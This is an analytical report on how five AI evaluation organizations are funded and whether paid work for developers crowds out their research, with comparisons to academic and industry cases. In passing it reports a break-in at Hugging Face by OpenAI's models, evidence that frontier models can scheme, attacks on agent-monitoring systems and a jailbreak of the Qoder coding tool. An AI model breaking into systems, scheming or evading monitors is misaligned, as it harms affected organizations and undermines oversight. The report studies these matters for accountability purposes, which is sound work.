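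The three nonprofits have published a good deal about their income, but the two companies have published very little. None of the five appears to publish how its staff divide their time between work for clients and their own research.

| Evaluator | Legal form | Income | Share from developers | Rules on paid work | Published work over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | $13.6 million in 2024 | None in money; free tokens | No payment from AI companies and no gifts from frontier developers' employees | Posts assessing a developer's models, claims or systems rose from 2 in 2025 to 8 in 2026 |
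| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Over $30 million in commitments for 2025 | At most 10% | Market rates for developers; keeps the right to publish what isn't confidential | No yearly count |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | $10.3 million raised in 2025 | Not given; clients listed without prices | Charges at least what consultants do; wants full editorial control | In 2025, 30% fewer reports and papers but 2.7 times as many short data analyses |
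| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation; a sponsored nonprofit project until January 2026 | Not given | Not given | Chooses its own research; reserves board seats for "mission directors" | Too soon after the change to compare |
| Irregular | Venture-backed company | "Millions" in yearly revenue, plus $80 million from investors | Not given; OpenAI and Anthropic are customers | No known limit | No yearly count |

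### Income on the record

ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, an entry in its database of nonprofit tax filings, puts METR's 2024 revenue at $13.6 million. Contributions made up 99.7% of it and investment income the rest. METR reported nothing under "program services", where nonprofits normally enter fees for their work, so its paid advice to the European AI Office probably began after 2024.

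The entry does not separately list the free access and tokens that METR has received from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so METR looks slightly more self-sufficient than it is.

METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on pay, and had $5.4 million left, enough for eight months at the same rate. Some of that surplus may have been money for later years. Nonprofits often have to record all of a multi-year gift when the donor promises it, and METR announced its first very large grant, from the Audacious Project, in October 2024.

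A tax filing can also be very misleading. Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc* lists a 2024 filing in which Epoch AI had an income of $180,010, including $100,000 from program services. Paid work was therefore more than half of the income in the filing, but the filing covers only a small part of Epoch's finances. Epoch AI (2026) reports raising $10.3 million in 2025, 40% more than the year before, which implies about $7.4 million in 2024, and the income in the filing is roughly 2% of that. Epoch was still leaving its fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles money for projects without a separate legal existence, and most of its finances were presumably in the sponsor's accounts.

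Epoch's other disclosures allow a rough estimate of its contract income. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, and those dated 2025 with a published amount come to just under $10 million. That leaves about $0.3 million of the year's total for everything else, including smaller gifts, a Schmidt Sciences grant of unstated size, and 13 commissioned projects and consultations. The same subtraction for 2024 leaves about $3.1 million.

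Either figure could be badly wrong, since Epoch may spread a large grant over several years in its accounts. If it counted only half of an $8.5 million grant from Coefficient Giving in 2025, up to $4.6 million could have come from other sources. Paid work might then have supplied between a few percent and nearly half of Epoch's money. Outsiders cannot tell how much Epoch depends on its clients, even though it is one of the most open organizations in the field.

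FAR.AI's figure of over $30 million consists of commitments, some of which may pay for work in later years, so it isn't comparable with METR's revenue.

Among the companies, Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million and reached "millions in annual revenue". According to Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*, the money came in two rounds a few weeks apart, and the company had 25 employees. Its founders told the newspaper that they had revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic, including for joint research. Irregular's two UK government contracts totaled only about £750,000, so developers may well supply most of its revenue.

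At the budget model's illustrative $400,000 per staff-year, $80 million would employ 25 people for eight years without any sales. Irregular can therefore afford research that no customer has ordered, for now. But its investors will eventually want a return, and if revenue disappoints them, Irregular could start by cutting research that helps its competitors as much as itself.

Apollo Research's announcement of its new legal form does not state Apollo's revenue or how much investors put in. Before the change, Apollo relied at least partly on grants. Open Philanthropy, for example, recommended $2,178,700 for Apollo's general support, in addition to money it had given in June 2023.

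### Refusing, limiting and pricing developers' money

METR has tightened its rules on donations from employees of AI companies. Barnes once said METR was open to such gifts as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

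AI company employees who donate to METR aren't buying an assessment, but many own shares in their company, and a bad report could make those shares less valuable. The stricter rule of refusing their donations removes that problem but may mean losing a lot of money, because these employees are often well paid and more likely than most people to care about METR's subject. An evaluator with fewer donors might not be able to afford that loss.

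Refusing payment also means that donors pay for work a developer benefits from. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts without payment. If all three attended every day, they put in 18 person-days, not counting time spent writing.

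FAR.AI has much the same concern but reaches the opposite conclusion. Its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, says it charges for-profit developers market rates where practical to avoid subsidizing private companies. Nonprofits and public bodies can get discounted or free help. FAR.AI limits developers' money to 10% of its yearly revenue to keep paying clients from gaining too much influence. It promises to disclose the actual share, but the page has no figure.

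FAR.AI's 10% cap on developer funding prevents paid work for developers from dominating the organization, but also from financing much of its research. Under the cap, developers can supply at most one-ninth as much as all other sources combined. If FAR.AI received $30 million from other sources in a year, it could earn about $3.3 million from developers. At the prices in the budget model, where clients pay $600,000 for a staff-year that costs $400,000, that work would occupy between five and six people and leave a surplus of $1.1 million. The surplus would pay for fewer than three researchers, while FAR.AI planned to expand from 15 to more than 30 with money it had already secured, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

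The limit also rises and falls with donations. If other income fell to $9 million, developers could contribute only $1 million, so FAR.AI would have to turn away contracts just when it most needed money. That is probably good for its independence, but it means developers' fees can't make up for lost donations if donors lose interest.

FAR.AI's policy covers money from charities that act for developers. One of FAR.AI's main supporters is the AI Safety Fund, which the developers' Frontier Model Forum supports. The policy page doesn't make clear whether the fund's grants count toward the 10%, and it has no rule for free computing credits.

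FAR.AI has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. It may delay publishing a finding to prevent harm, such as when a developer hasn't yet fixed a flaw, but not to protect a company from competitors. This right covers only what isn't confidential. FAR.AI sometimes signs non-disclosure agreements and gives the client ownership of the work, and it admits that it often can't comment on tests of unreleased models. It refuses any agreement that would stop it from commenting freely on models that anyone can use.

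Epoch sets no cap. It charges at least as much as industry consultants and considers whether a project will produce something public, teach it something about AI, and leave it with full editorial control. It names its clients and briefly describes each project, though it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. Its clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic, an investment firm, a hedge fund's AI lab and the EU AI Office. Unlike most evaluators, Epoch lets readers check whether it has worked for a company it writes about.

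Epoch also earns income by investing part of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks, on the theory that it will have more to spend if AI becomes more important. The Illinois rule on auditors' financial interests might force an evaluator to give up such investments before it could audit developers.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch's openness about clients matters partly because it was once late to disclose a funder. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of original and very difficult mathematics problems for measuring how well AI models can reason. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch didn't disclose this until December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

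People also complained about OpenAI's access to many of the problems and their solutions, which it had only verbally agreed not to train models on. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. Besiroglu accepted that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open with the contributors.

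None of this proves that OpenAI trained on the problems or that the score was wrong. But outsiders had to trust OpenAI on both points, and an outside benchmark is supposed to remove the need for that trust. A different contract could have avoided most of the damage without changing who paid. Epoch now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and data access agreements, which it had failed to make clear.

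OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, the next and hardest set. It has 50 problems, of which two are public and 20 are in a private holdout set. OpenAI presumably has the other 28. If a model did much better on those 28 than on the 20 it couldn't have seen, that would suggest it had trained on the 28.

This check can catch only fairly blatant cheating. If a model can honestly solve 30% of problems at this level, its two scores could easily differ by 20 percentage points through luck, because each group has so few problems. Only a gap of more than about 26 points would be statistically significant at the 95% level. A larger holdout set would make smaller differences detectable, but the problems are expensive because only good mathematicians can write them.

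One developer's money helped create FrontierMath, and Epoch has since used it in paid work for another, an evaluation of Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician". Coefficient Giving gave $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, and Schmidt Sciences funded a pilot of a related benchmark made of unsolved problems. OpenAI is still a client, and in 2026 it paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data and for software to check answers to the unsolved problems.

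### Apollo becomes a company

Apollo Research said it became a public benefit corporation mainly because developers and others wanted more of its research and evaluations, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand. It also expects AI safety to become a large market and wants to influence how that market develops. Investors led by the venture firm 50Y funded the new company in a seed round.

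Apollo's new product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents and is meant to catch dangerous behavior before it causes an incident. A separate team builds it. If it sells well, Apollo could increase its income without needing a skilled evaluator for every sale.

The product creates new conflicts of interest, though. Apollo is first seeking customers among companies at the frontier of building or using agents, which could include the developers whose models it evaluates. It might hesitate to criticize a big customer. It also has a reason to overstate findings about scheming, because alarming results could help it sell monitoring software. Apollo's evaluations may be honest, but readers now have to consider both possible biases.

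Apollo has reserved two board seats for mission directors, who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The board had three seats when Apollo announced this, and the second mission director would join when it expanded to six. Mission directors would hold a third of the seats at either size, so the other directors could outvote them unless mission directors have special voting rights.

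The change also raised the question of who owned research that donors had paid for. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. The nonprofit is supposed to spend its remaining funds on its original mission, perhaps by supporting other people's work on evaluations. Apollo's announcement doesn't give the price, so it's unclear whether donors got a good deal.

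Apollo says it is expanding its research. It still expects some philanthropic support, so it evidently doesn't count on income from evaluations and software to cover all its costs.

Apollo's staff were already testing models frequently before the change. In a job advertisement from late 2025, Apollo described an "evals engineer" who would run evaluation campaigns on major developers' models every couple of weeks, or about 25 a year. It also advertised separate posts for research scientists and engineers, and said that it chooses its own research agenda and what it publishes.

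Separate posts could protect research from release deadlines, as long as the engineers can handle a difficult campaign without the scientists' help. Running so many tests could also help research, because the engineers would learn how different models behave and might notice something worth studying. The advertisement also included Apollo's first full-time legal post. Whoever took that job would presumably spend some time on contracts with developers, a cost not included in a count of testing hours.

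### What they published

METR published more assessments of individual developers' work without receiving any fees from developers. The dated posts in its *Updates* include no assessment of a particular developer's models, claims or systems in 2023 or 2024, two in 2025, and eight in 2026 up to early November. Of the eight in 2026, four reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, two were pre-release evaluations, and two described attacks on developers' systems for monitoring their agents. Six concerned Anthropic.

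The list is incomplete, omitting METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for instance, and METR had been testing models since 2023, so part of the rise may come from what METR chooses to post there. But the increase is large and fits other evidence that METR was doing more for developers, such as the investigation at OpenAI.

METR also continued to publish research. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June 2026, lists research notes on how assumptions affect METR's estimates of task length and on whether models can control what appears in their written reasoning. METR publicly released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations, whose intended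 users included at least one government unit.

The assessments used some of this research. For its report on AI agents inside four developers, METR used four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenge tasks. One of the benchmarks, MirrorCode, tests whether agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. METR had paid Epoch to help develop it, so donations to METR became contract income for Epoch and helped fund a test that METR used in an unpaid assessment of the developers.

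METR was also hiring staff during this period, including a chief operating officer and several researchers, and it attributed this to donors' support and candidates' interest. More staff could explain why research and assessments both continued. It is impossible to say how much more research the same people would have done without the assessments.

Epoch is the only one of the five with clear figures for two consecutive years. It published 14 reports and papers in 2025, down 30% from 2024, when it must have published about 20. Over the same period, its short data analyses rose from about 14 to 38 and its newsletter issues from about four to 40. Its spending rose by 70% to $5 million.

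Epoch published fewer papers that year while also completing 13 commissioned projects and consultations, so the commissioned work may have displaced some research. But Epoch says it moved to shorter, more frequent publications because AI was developing faster, and the increase in those publications supports this. A good short analysis may also be more useful to a busy reader than a long paper. The publication count doesn't show whether Epoch did less research or published it in smaller pieces.

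Some of Epoch's papers were commissioned. Google DeepMind paid for a report on how far AI could advance by 2030, and for a paper Epoch wrote with DeepMind researchers on combining scores from different benchmarks. Epoch then used that paper's method to launch its Capabilities Index, which gives each AI model a single score based on many tests. This is probably the best example among the five of a contract adding to an evaluator's research, because Epoch continued to benefit after the client had its paper. But because DeepMind chose to fund the subject, the original paper doesn't fully count as open research.

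Epoch AI sells much of the same work it gives away. *What is Epoch?* describes the organization's program for tracking AI models and hardware as both a public good and a paid service. A client who buys data Epoch would have collected anyway takes up less staff time than one who wants something entirely new.

FAR.AI mentions its tests of GPT-5 in its public writing, mostly as background. In *From Discovery to Deployment*, it cites them to argue that determined people can still misuse models despite better safeguards. It publishes more detail about models that are already public. In September 2026, for example, it reported that an attack on the coding tool Qoder had succeeded on 27 of 30 malicious requests. It also compared the safeguards of four frontier models, two of them from OpenAI and Anthropic, under identical conditions. A contract that restricted comment on public models would have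 made such a comparison risky.

In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI asked for up to $4 million more a year for areas its existing donors didn't support, including red-teaming. If developers' fees paid for that red-teaming, they wouldn't replace donations, but they could still take researchers away from other projects.

Apollo Research's *About Apollo* describes a steady mixture of testing and research. In 2024 Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 before release and published early evidence that frontier models can scheme. In 2025 it ran evaluations for all the major developers, studied with OpenAI how to train models not to scheme, and published an analysis of the risks of using AI inside developers. For 2026 it planned to add a product without dropping any of this work. Apollo chose which achievements to list, so the list wouldn't show a decline in its less prominent work.

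According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular*, the UK government and Anthropic have both adopted SOLVE, Irregular's framework for scoring the difficulty of hacking challenges, and Anthropic used it to assess risks from Claude 4. Sequoia led the investment in Irregular and has an interest in praising it, but the adoption of SOLVE suggests that a commercial evaluator can gain from publishing a method. Developers and governments that use SOLVE to measure risk may be more inclined to hire Irregular to do the measuring. Irregular has less reason to publish the challenges themselves, because competitors could use them.

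### Why the comparison can't establish cause

Epoch provides the best evidence of cross-subsidy because it has an explicit policy of spending profits on public research. But it doesn't publish the profit on its contracts, so the size of the subsidy is unknown. Irregular may be funding its research with investors' money rather than a surplus from customers. On displacement, METR's growing number of assessments suggests that the demands on an evaluator's staff can rise whether or not anyone pays for the work.

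Donors' behavior toward Epoch is more informative. Epoch's largest donor, Coefficient Giving, lists grants to it of about $7.1 million in 2023, $4.1 million in 2024, $8.6 million in 2025 and $26.1 million in 2026. Epoch worked for several developers in those years. Some of these grants probably cover more than one year, and Coefficient might have given more if Epoch had had no clients. Still, an evaluator can take commercial work without a large drop in donations, even after a dispute as public as the one over FrontierMath.

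The five organizations chose how to fund themselves, so it is very hard to tell how the funding affected their work. METR could refuse developers' money because it had donors willing to replace it. Irregular could attract venture capital because cybersecurity already had paying customers. If METR publishes more open research than Irregular, the main reason may be that its founders wanted to do open research and then looked for donors who would support it.

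All five evaluators have also survived, so this sample may make several funding choices look safer than they are. It leaves out any evaluator that closed because it underpriced its contracts and ran out of money, or because it refused contracts and never found enough donors.

Several of the five evaluators share funders or people, so they aren't really separate cases. Schmidt Sciences supports METR, FAR.AI and Epoch, and Coefficient Giving has supported Epoch, FAR.AI and Apollo. Ajeya Cotra works at METR and was on Epoch's board in January 2026. A change in one foundation's priorities could affect most of the group at once, whatever contracts they had signed. Demand for evaluations was also rising for all five as models became more capable, and better AI tools probably made some research faster.

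Publication counts also treat a one-page data analysis and a randomized trial as equal. Staff time would be a better measure. Evaluators could record how many days each person spends on paid assessments, unpaid assessments and open research, and publish the totals without revealing anything about a client.

Those records would allow a more convincing test. An evaluator could compare how much time its researchers spent on their own projects in months with several model releases and in months with none. Developers time their releases for reasons mostly unrelated to an evaluator's research, so if research time fell sharply in the busy months and didn't recover afterwards, that would be good evidence that assessments displace research. Making the same comparison at METR and at a paid evaluator could help separate the effect of doing the assessments from the effect of being paid for them.

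## How contract income has affected research in other fields

Universities have worked for paying clients for much longer than AI evaluators have. Economists have tracked the publications of hundreds or thousands of academics who work with companies. Most of these academics draw a salary whether or not they find a client, which few evaluation organizations can offer their staff, but both groups face a similar choice about how to use their time.

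### Academics with industry money

Hottenrott and Thorwarth (2010), in *Industry funding of university research and scientific productivity*, studied 678 professors at 46 German universities. Professors who got a larger share of their research budget from industry published fewer and lower-quality papers in the following years. But other inventors cited their patents more often, so their applied work may have improved. An AI evaluator funded by paid assessments might similarly produce better tests but fewer papers.

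Industry's share of a professor's budget is fairly comparable to contract income's share of an evaluator's revenue. But it's hard to be sure that the money caused the decline in publishing. A professor who is losing interest in academic publishing may look for industry money for that reason, and would have published less anyway. Counting only papers from later years doesn't remove this problem.

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Industry Collaboration*, Banal-Estañol, Jofre-Bonet and Lawson (2015) followed 3,991 engineers at 40 UK universities between 1986 and 2007. They calculated what share of each engineer's public grant money over the previous five years came from projects with an industrial partner. They then compared each engineer with their own record in other years, so that lasting differences in talent wouldn't affect the result.

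People also change, however, and an engineer may get better at publishing and at finding good partners at the same time. The researchers therefore used instruments, which are outside factors that affect someone's chance of finding a partner but shouldn't directly affect what that person publishes. Their instruments were the number of manufacturers near the university and the whole department's share of industry funding. The second is open to some doubt, because a department with a lot of industry money might also have better equipment.

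Publications rose with the industry share until that share reached 31%, and fell at higher shares. The table applies the main model's coefficients to a lecturer, the most junior rank in the study, who has no patents.

| Public grant money in the previous five years | Predicted papers per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Some, with no industrial partners | 0.95 |
| 31% with industrial partners | 1.21 |
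| 50% | 1.15 |
| 72% | 0.95 |
| 100% | 0.63 |

At the peak of the curve, a lecturer publishes about 27% more than a colleague whose grants have no industrial partners, but a lecturer with partners on every grant publishes about a third less than that colleague. When the researchers left out the instrumental variables, the curve was flatter and peaked later. They suspect that the engineers who worked most with industry also had unusually good partners, which would make heavy involvement look less harmful than it is.

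The shape of the curve is more reliable than the 31% peak, which fell to 17% when Banal-Estañol and colleagues counted only the last two years of grants. The effect came from applied papers and was not significant for basic science papers. The researchers think the curve could explain why earlier studies disagreed, since fitting a straight line will show a gain or a loss depending on how much the academics studied already work with industry.

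A 31% share may not be a safe limit for evaluators. A public research council awarded these grants after peer review, and the companies added cash or services to projects that academics led. An evaluator's contract exists to serve the client, so the same share of contract work could do more damage. But the researchers expect that also counting companies' direct funding would move the peak to a higher share.

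The result also bears on whether to separate testing from research. According to the table, two engineers who each have half their grant money in industry projects would together publish about 2.3 papers a year. If one had no industry projects and the other had only industry projects, they would publish about 1.6. Banal-Estañol and colleagues conclude that universities may lose research by dividing the tasks between different people. This counts against the idea that a separate testing team is the best way to protect an evaluator's research, although release deadlines may interrupt a shared team's research more than a joint engineering project does.

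### A natural experiment with grants

The best answer to the selection problem comes from the budget rules of Eurostars, an EU program that gives grants to small companies and their partners for joint projects. Experts score all the applications together, but each country pays only for its own participants. A project can therefore lose out to one with a lower score because one partner's country has run out of money.

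*The effect of publicly co-funded industry-science collaboration on scientific production* (Hünermund, Lopes-Bento and Pellens, 2026) compares 682 scientists who applied for public grants to work with companies, about half of whom got funding. Before they applied, funded and unfunded scientists in projects of similar quality had similar publication records. The grants didn't reduce the scientists' total publications or push them toward more applied topics. Papers written with industry co-authors rose by about 25%, and the funded scientists were still working with companies more often a decade after the program.

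The average scientist in the sample wrote 0.4 papers a year with an industry co-author, so the 25% increase is only about one extra such paper every ten years. The projects were also fairly small, with an average grant of €192,000 and an average length of 28 months, or about €82,000 a year. These scientists published more than four papers a year, so the project was probably a modest part of their work. The result fits the rising part of the UK curve, but it can't show what happens to an organization that earns half its income from clients.

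The comparison also leaves out the effect of time spent on bidding, because the scientists who missed out had taken part in proposals too. Evaluators can't ignore that time, since the 17 bidders that lost the UK institute's large contract to Rethink Priorities presumably all spent staff time on bids that earned them nothing.

### Secrecy and the choice of questions

Even if academics do as much research as before, their sponsors may stop them from publishing it. In *Delay and secrecy*, Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole (2011) analyzed 1,060 survey responses from researchers at German universities and research institutes. The survey asked whether outside sponsors had delayed publication or banned it partly or completely. Among researchers with industry sponsors, 41% reported a partial or complete ban, compared with 7% of those with other outside sponsors.

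Czarnitzki and colleagues found that a 10% increase in industry's share of a researcher's outside funding raised the chance of delay or secrecy by 4.4 percentage points, from about 25% for an average researcher. Researchers who care less about publishing may be more willing to take industry money, which would exaggerate the effect. The result held when they modeled who gets outside funding, and when they separately used instrumental variables for the industry share.

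Companies have also reported similar restrictions. In an earlier survey that Czarnitzki and colleagues cite, 58% of 210 life-science companies said they typically required researchers to keep information confidential for more than six months. A biologist's result may be just as useful after six months, but by then an AI developer may have replaced the model that an evaluator tested. The EU's Code of Practice looks less restrictive, normally allowing 30 business days for delaying independent findings after release. OpenAI's contract excerpts, which require written approval, look more like the restrictions in these surveys.

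Large clients may also influence which questions researchers ask. Hottenrott and Lawson (2013), in *Research grants, sources of ideas and the effects on academic research*, surveyed science and engineering groups at German universities. The more of its budget a group got from industry, the more likely large companies were to influence its research. After the study controlled for researchers' earlier ability, groups that took ideas from large companies published less over the next seven years and received fewer citations. The study found no such effect on publications for groups that took ideas from small and medium-sized companies.

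Hottenrott and Lawson suggest that large companies have more influence over research because they pay more and can send their own researchers to work on a project. This is discouraging for evaluators, because nearly all their possible private clients are very large, and AI developers can do both. However, a manufacturer's technical problem may be far from the questions that interest other scientists, while a frontier developer has the models that evaluators want to study, so OpenAI's suggestions could easily be good research ideas. The greater danger is that evaluators will neglect questions that no developer wants to ask.

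Blandinières and Pellens also warn that too much engagement with industry might steer science toward subjects useful to companies. The Eurostars study found no such change, but a single grant of that size may not be enough to redirect someone's career.

### Time spent advising clients

Fudickar, Hottenrott and Lawson (2016), in *What's the Price of Consulting?*, measured the time academics spend on consulting, which is more useful for judging displacement than the money most of these studies measure. They asked 951 academics in Germany how they divided a normal working week. About 44% did some consulting, and those who did spent 12.2% of their time on it, or about five hours of a 40-hour week.

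The researchers found that academics who consulted published no fewer papers over the next five years, after allowing for the kinds of people who choose to consult. But those who consulted more were more likely to stop publishing altogether. About 14% of the whole sample published nothing in those five years. Some may have moved into full-time advice or administration.

An evaluator's total output might likewise stay steady for a while even as a few researchers gradually come to work only for clients. But in the budget model's example, contracts take between 29% and 42% of all staff time, far more than these academics spent on consulting.

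The study also separated public from private clients. Academics who advised public bodies received fewer citations per paper, perhaps because they wrote about narrower, more practical subjects. Banal-Estañol and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Goldfarb of 221 NASA-funded academics, which found that those who received repeated funding published less. Government money therefore doesn't guarantee freedom from the client's priorities. METR's advice to the European AI Office and SecureBio's work on biological tests could both be valuable to the public even if they produce little that other researchers cite.

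### How evaluators differ from academics

Academic researchers and AI evaluators probably differ most in their base funding. A professor who turns down a contract still has a salary and usually a laboratory. METR's donors give it some of the same freedom, but Irregular has to find customers or spend its investors' money. Academics can also choose among many companies, while an evaluator that loses one developer may lose a large part of its market.

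Professors' reputations and promotions depend on publishing, whereas an evaluator's staff may earn just as much respect for a confidential report that changes a developer's plans as for a published paper. Evaluators also work in a faster-moving field. The UK study averaged funding over five years, but a frontier evaluator may see several generations of models in that time, so if it spends a few months on routine tests, it can miss the chance to study one generation.

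These differences suggest that client work would start to harm an evaluator's research at a lower share than it does at a university. Access to unreleased models could have the opposite effect. Academics rarely need anything from a company as badly as evaluators need these models, and a contract that provides access may help research more through that access than through its fee.

### Fraunhofer's base funding

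Germany's Fraunhofer Society does far more contract research than any AI evaluator. In 2011, Czarnitzki and colleagues reported that it had 59 institutes and about 17,000 employees. The federal and state governments provide base funding for roughly 30% of its contract research budget. The institutes earn the rest from companies and from public research projects they compete for. They can use the base funding to develop a method before any client wants to buy it.

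Fraunhofer began linking base funding to success in winning contracts in the 1970s. Analysts usually describe the formula as a fixed amount for each institute plus a supplement that grows with its income from companies. The supplement per euro earned is highest while companies provide roughly a quarter to a little over half of the institute's budget. It drops sharply beyond that range, so institutes have good reason to seek clients but much less reason to rely on them entirely.

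FAR.AI instead caps developers' money at 10% of its revenue. Donors to evaluators could copy the Fraunhofer approach by supplementing contract income up to some level and then reducing the supplement. In the budget model, donations would then rise with contracts instead of falling. One objection is that donors would be rewarding evaluators for pleasing developers. This matters more when the client wants a favorable safety report than when it wants a better machine.

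Evaluations of Fraunhofer have focused heavily on its clients. Comin, Licht, Pellens and Schubert (2019) found in *Do Companies Benefit from Public Research Organizations?* that sales and productivity grew faster at companies that spent more on Fraunhofer contracts. That is a good sign that the contracts are useful, but it doesn't show whether they funded the institutes' own research or displaced it.

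AI evaluators lack the two things that make this model stable. Fraunhofer has many clients in different industries, so losing one has little effect, and governments have supplied its base funding for decades. An evaluator with $6 million in contracts would need about $2.6 million a year in base funding for it to make up the same 30% of income. At $400,000 per staff-year, that would pay for six people to work on whatever they thought most important. The UK institute's Challenge Fund is no substitute, because its grants are small and each pays for a proposed project.

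### Underwriters Laboratories and its shares

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is probably the best-known case of a testing business that finances nonprofit research. It began in Chicago in 1894, testing electrical products for fire risks with support from insurers. Manufacturers pay UL to test their products against safety standards and to let products that pass carry its mark. UL now consists of a company, UL Solutions, which sells testing and certification, and two nonprofits. UL Research Institutes does safety research, and UL Standards & Engagement develops standards.

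UL Solutions went public in April 2024. Its nonprofit parent, UL Standards & Engagement, sold all the shares in the offering, so the company received nothing. The nonprofit initially sold 33.8 million shares at $28 each, for about $946 million before costs, and kept control of the company. If it invested that sum and spent 4% a year, it would spend about $38 million annually, more than FAR.AI's commitments for 2025.

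The sale of shares in UL Solutions made the nonprofit side less dependent on testing. The nonprofits can keep working through a bad year for the company, or if a product test becomes obsolete. But outside shareholders now own part of the business and will receive a share of future profits that would otherwise have gone to the nonprofits. These shareholders may also press the company to spend less on work that benefits the whole industry.

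UL's nonprofit kept shares in the commercial business and could sell some of them after the business had grown. Apollo Research's nonprofit was paid only once, when it sold its intellectual property to the new company. Donors who help an evaluator start a commercial arm might prefer UL's arrangement because it would let the nonprofit share in later profits.

Few AI evaluators could expect comparable sums, however. UL built its business over more than a century before selling shares in it. It can run much the same test for thousands of manufacturers, and a standard for a plug or a heater may need only occasional changes. Retailers, insurers and building inspectors often want to see a certification mark, so manufacturers keep coming back. An AI evaluator has a handful of clients, and its tests soon become too easy for new models. It also has no widely accepted standard that a model can pass.

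Secrecy is also less of an obstacle for UL. Its mark gives buyers the main result, and anyone can read the standard behind it. AI evaluators often have to keep their test questions private, so they can't easily turn a test into a public standard.

### Do donors give less?

The budget model's biggest unknown is how much donors reduce their gifts when an evaluator earns money elsewhere. Economists have studied this mostly with government grants. In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) used several years of data on more than 8,000 US charities, with instrumental variables because governments don't choose charities at random. They found that each extra dollar of government grants reduced other donations by about 75 cents.

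Nearly all of this loss occurred because the charities spent less on fundraising once they had the grant. Few donors seem to have cut their giving in response to the grant. The loss is far above the 33 cents at which contracts began to reduce research in the model's example, but an evaluator could avoid much of it by continuing to ask for donations after it signs a contract.

British evidence is more encouraging. In *Do Grants to Charities Crowd Out Other Income?*, Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014) compared charities that won lottery-funded grants with charities that applied and failed. This is fairer than comparing applicants with non-applicants, although the winners may still have had better plans. The grants didn't reduce the charities' other income overall, and small charities benefited most.

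Fees for services resemble contract income more than grants do. Okten and Weisbrod (2000), in *Determinants of Donations in Private Nonprofit Markets*, studied several kinds of US nonprofits and found no general tendency for such fees to reduce donations. However, a charity with successful services may attract both customers and donors, so fee income and donations could rise together even if the fees deterred some donors.

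None of these charities is much like an AI evaluator. Many charities raise money from large numbers of people who never read the charity's accounts. Evaluators rely on a few foundations with expert staff, who will know about a large contract and can change a grant by millions of dollars in response. These foundations don't always withdraw funding, as Epoch's grants show, but they may care more about independence than ordinary donors do. Independence is rarely an issue when a charity gets a grant to run a food bank.

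The effect on research also depends on whether donors respond to an evaluator's total contract income or to its surplus. A government grant often pays for work that the charity's donors already wanted, while most contract income pays for the client's test. In the budget model's example, $6 million of contracts leaves a surplus of $2 million. Research would fall from 20 staff-years to about 14 if donors withdrew 75 cents for every dollar of contract income, but would rise to about 21 if they withdrew 75 cents for every dollar of surplus. An evaluator that publishes only its total contract income may therefore look much richer to its donors than it is.

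## Dependence on the client and other ways to pay evaluators

Foundations have good reason to care about an evaluator's independence, because a client can influence an evaluator without asking it to change any results. A developer that releases several models a year will soon need another assessment, and it can hire someone else to do it. OpenAI pays its assessors regardless of what they find, but an evaluator that wants the next contract may still describe a worrying result more gently or drop a test that seems likely to embarrass the client, and its staff may hardly notice they are doing it.

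A developer's choice of evaluator can bias the public record even if every evaluator is honest. If three equally competent evaluators differ in how they interpret unclear results, and the developer always hires the one that interprets them most favorably, the published assessments will look better than the average of the three. Frontier developers have less choice of evaluator than most companies, since only a few evaluators can test for any one risk. But those evaluators also have few clients, so they can't easily replace one that leaves.

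Developers also decide which version of a model an evaluator sees, for how long, and with which records. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report might get one week with the next model while a friendlier competitor gets four, and would find it very hard to prove why.

### Enron's auditor

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen could have lost both fees if it had objected too strongly to Enron's accounts.

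Some of Andersen's staff saw the danger and met in February 2001 to discuss Enron, including the conflicts of interest of its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, who was earning money from a partnership while running the company's finances. According to Fox News (2015), Andersen decided to keep Enron as a client, estimating that the fees could reach $100 million a year, nearly twice what it already earned from Enron, and judging that it could manage the risks. That August, the whistle-blower Sherron Watkins told Andersen of serious concerns about Enron's off-the-books deals.

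Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved financial statements that overstated Enron's earnings by $586 million over nearly five years, and it admitted shredding documents after regulators began to investigate. In the Los Angeles Times article *Andersen's Reputation in Shreds*, a retired partner recalled that the firm's founder would quit if he couldn't change a client's mind.

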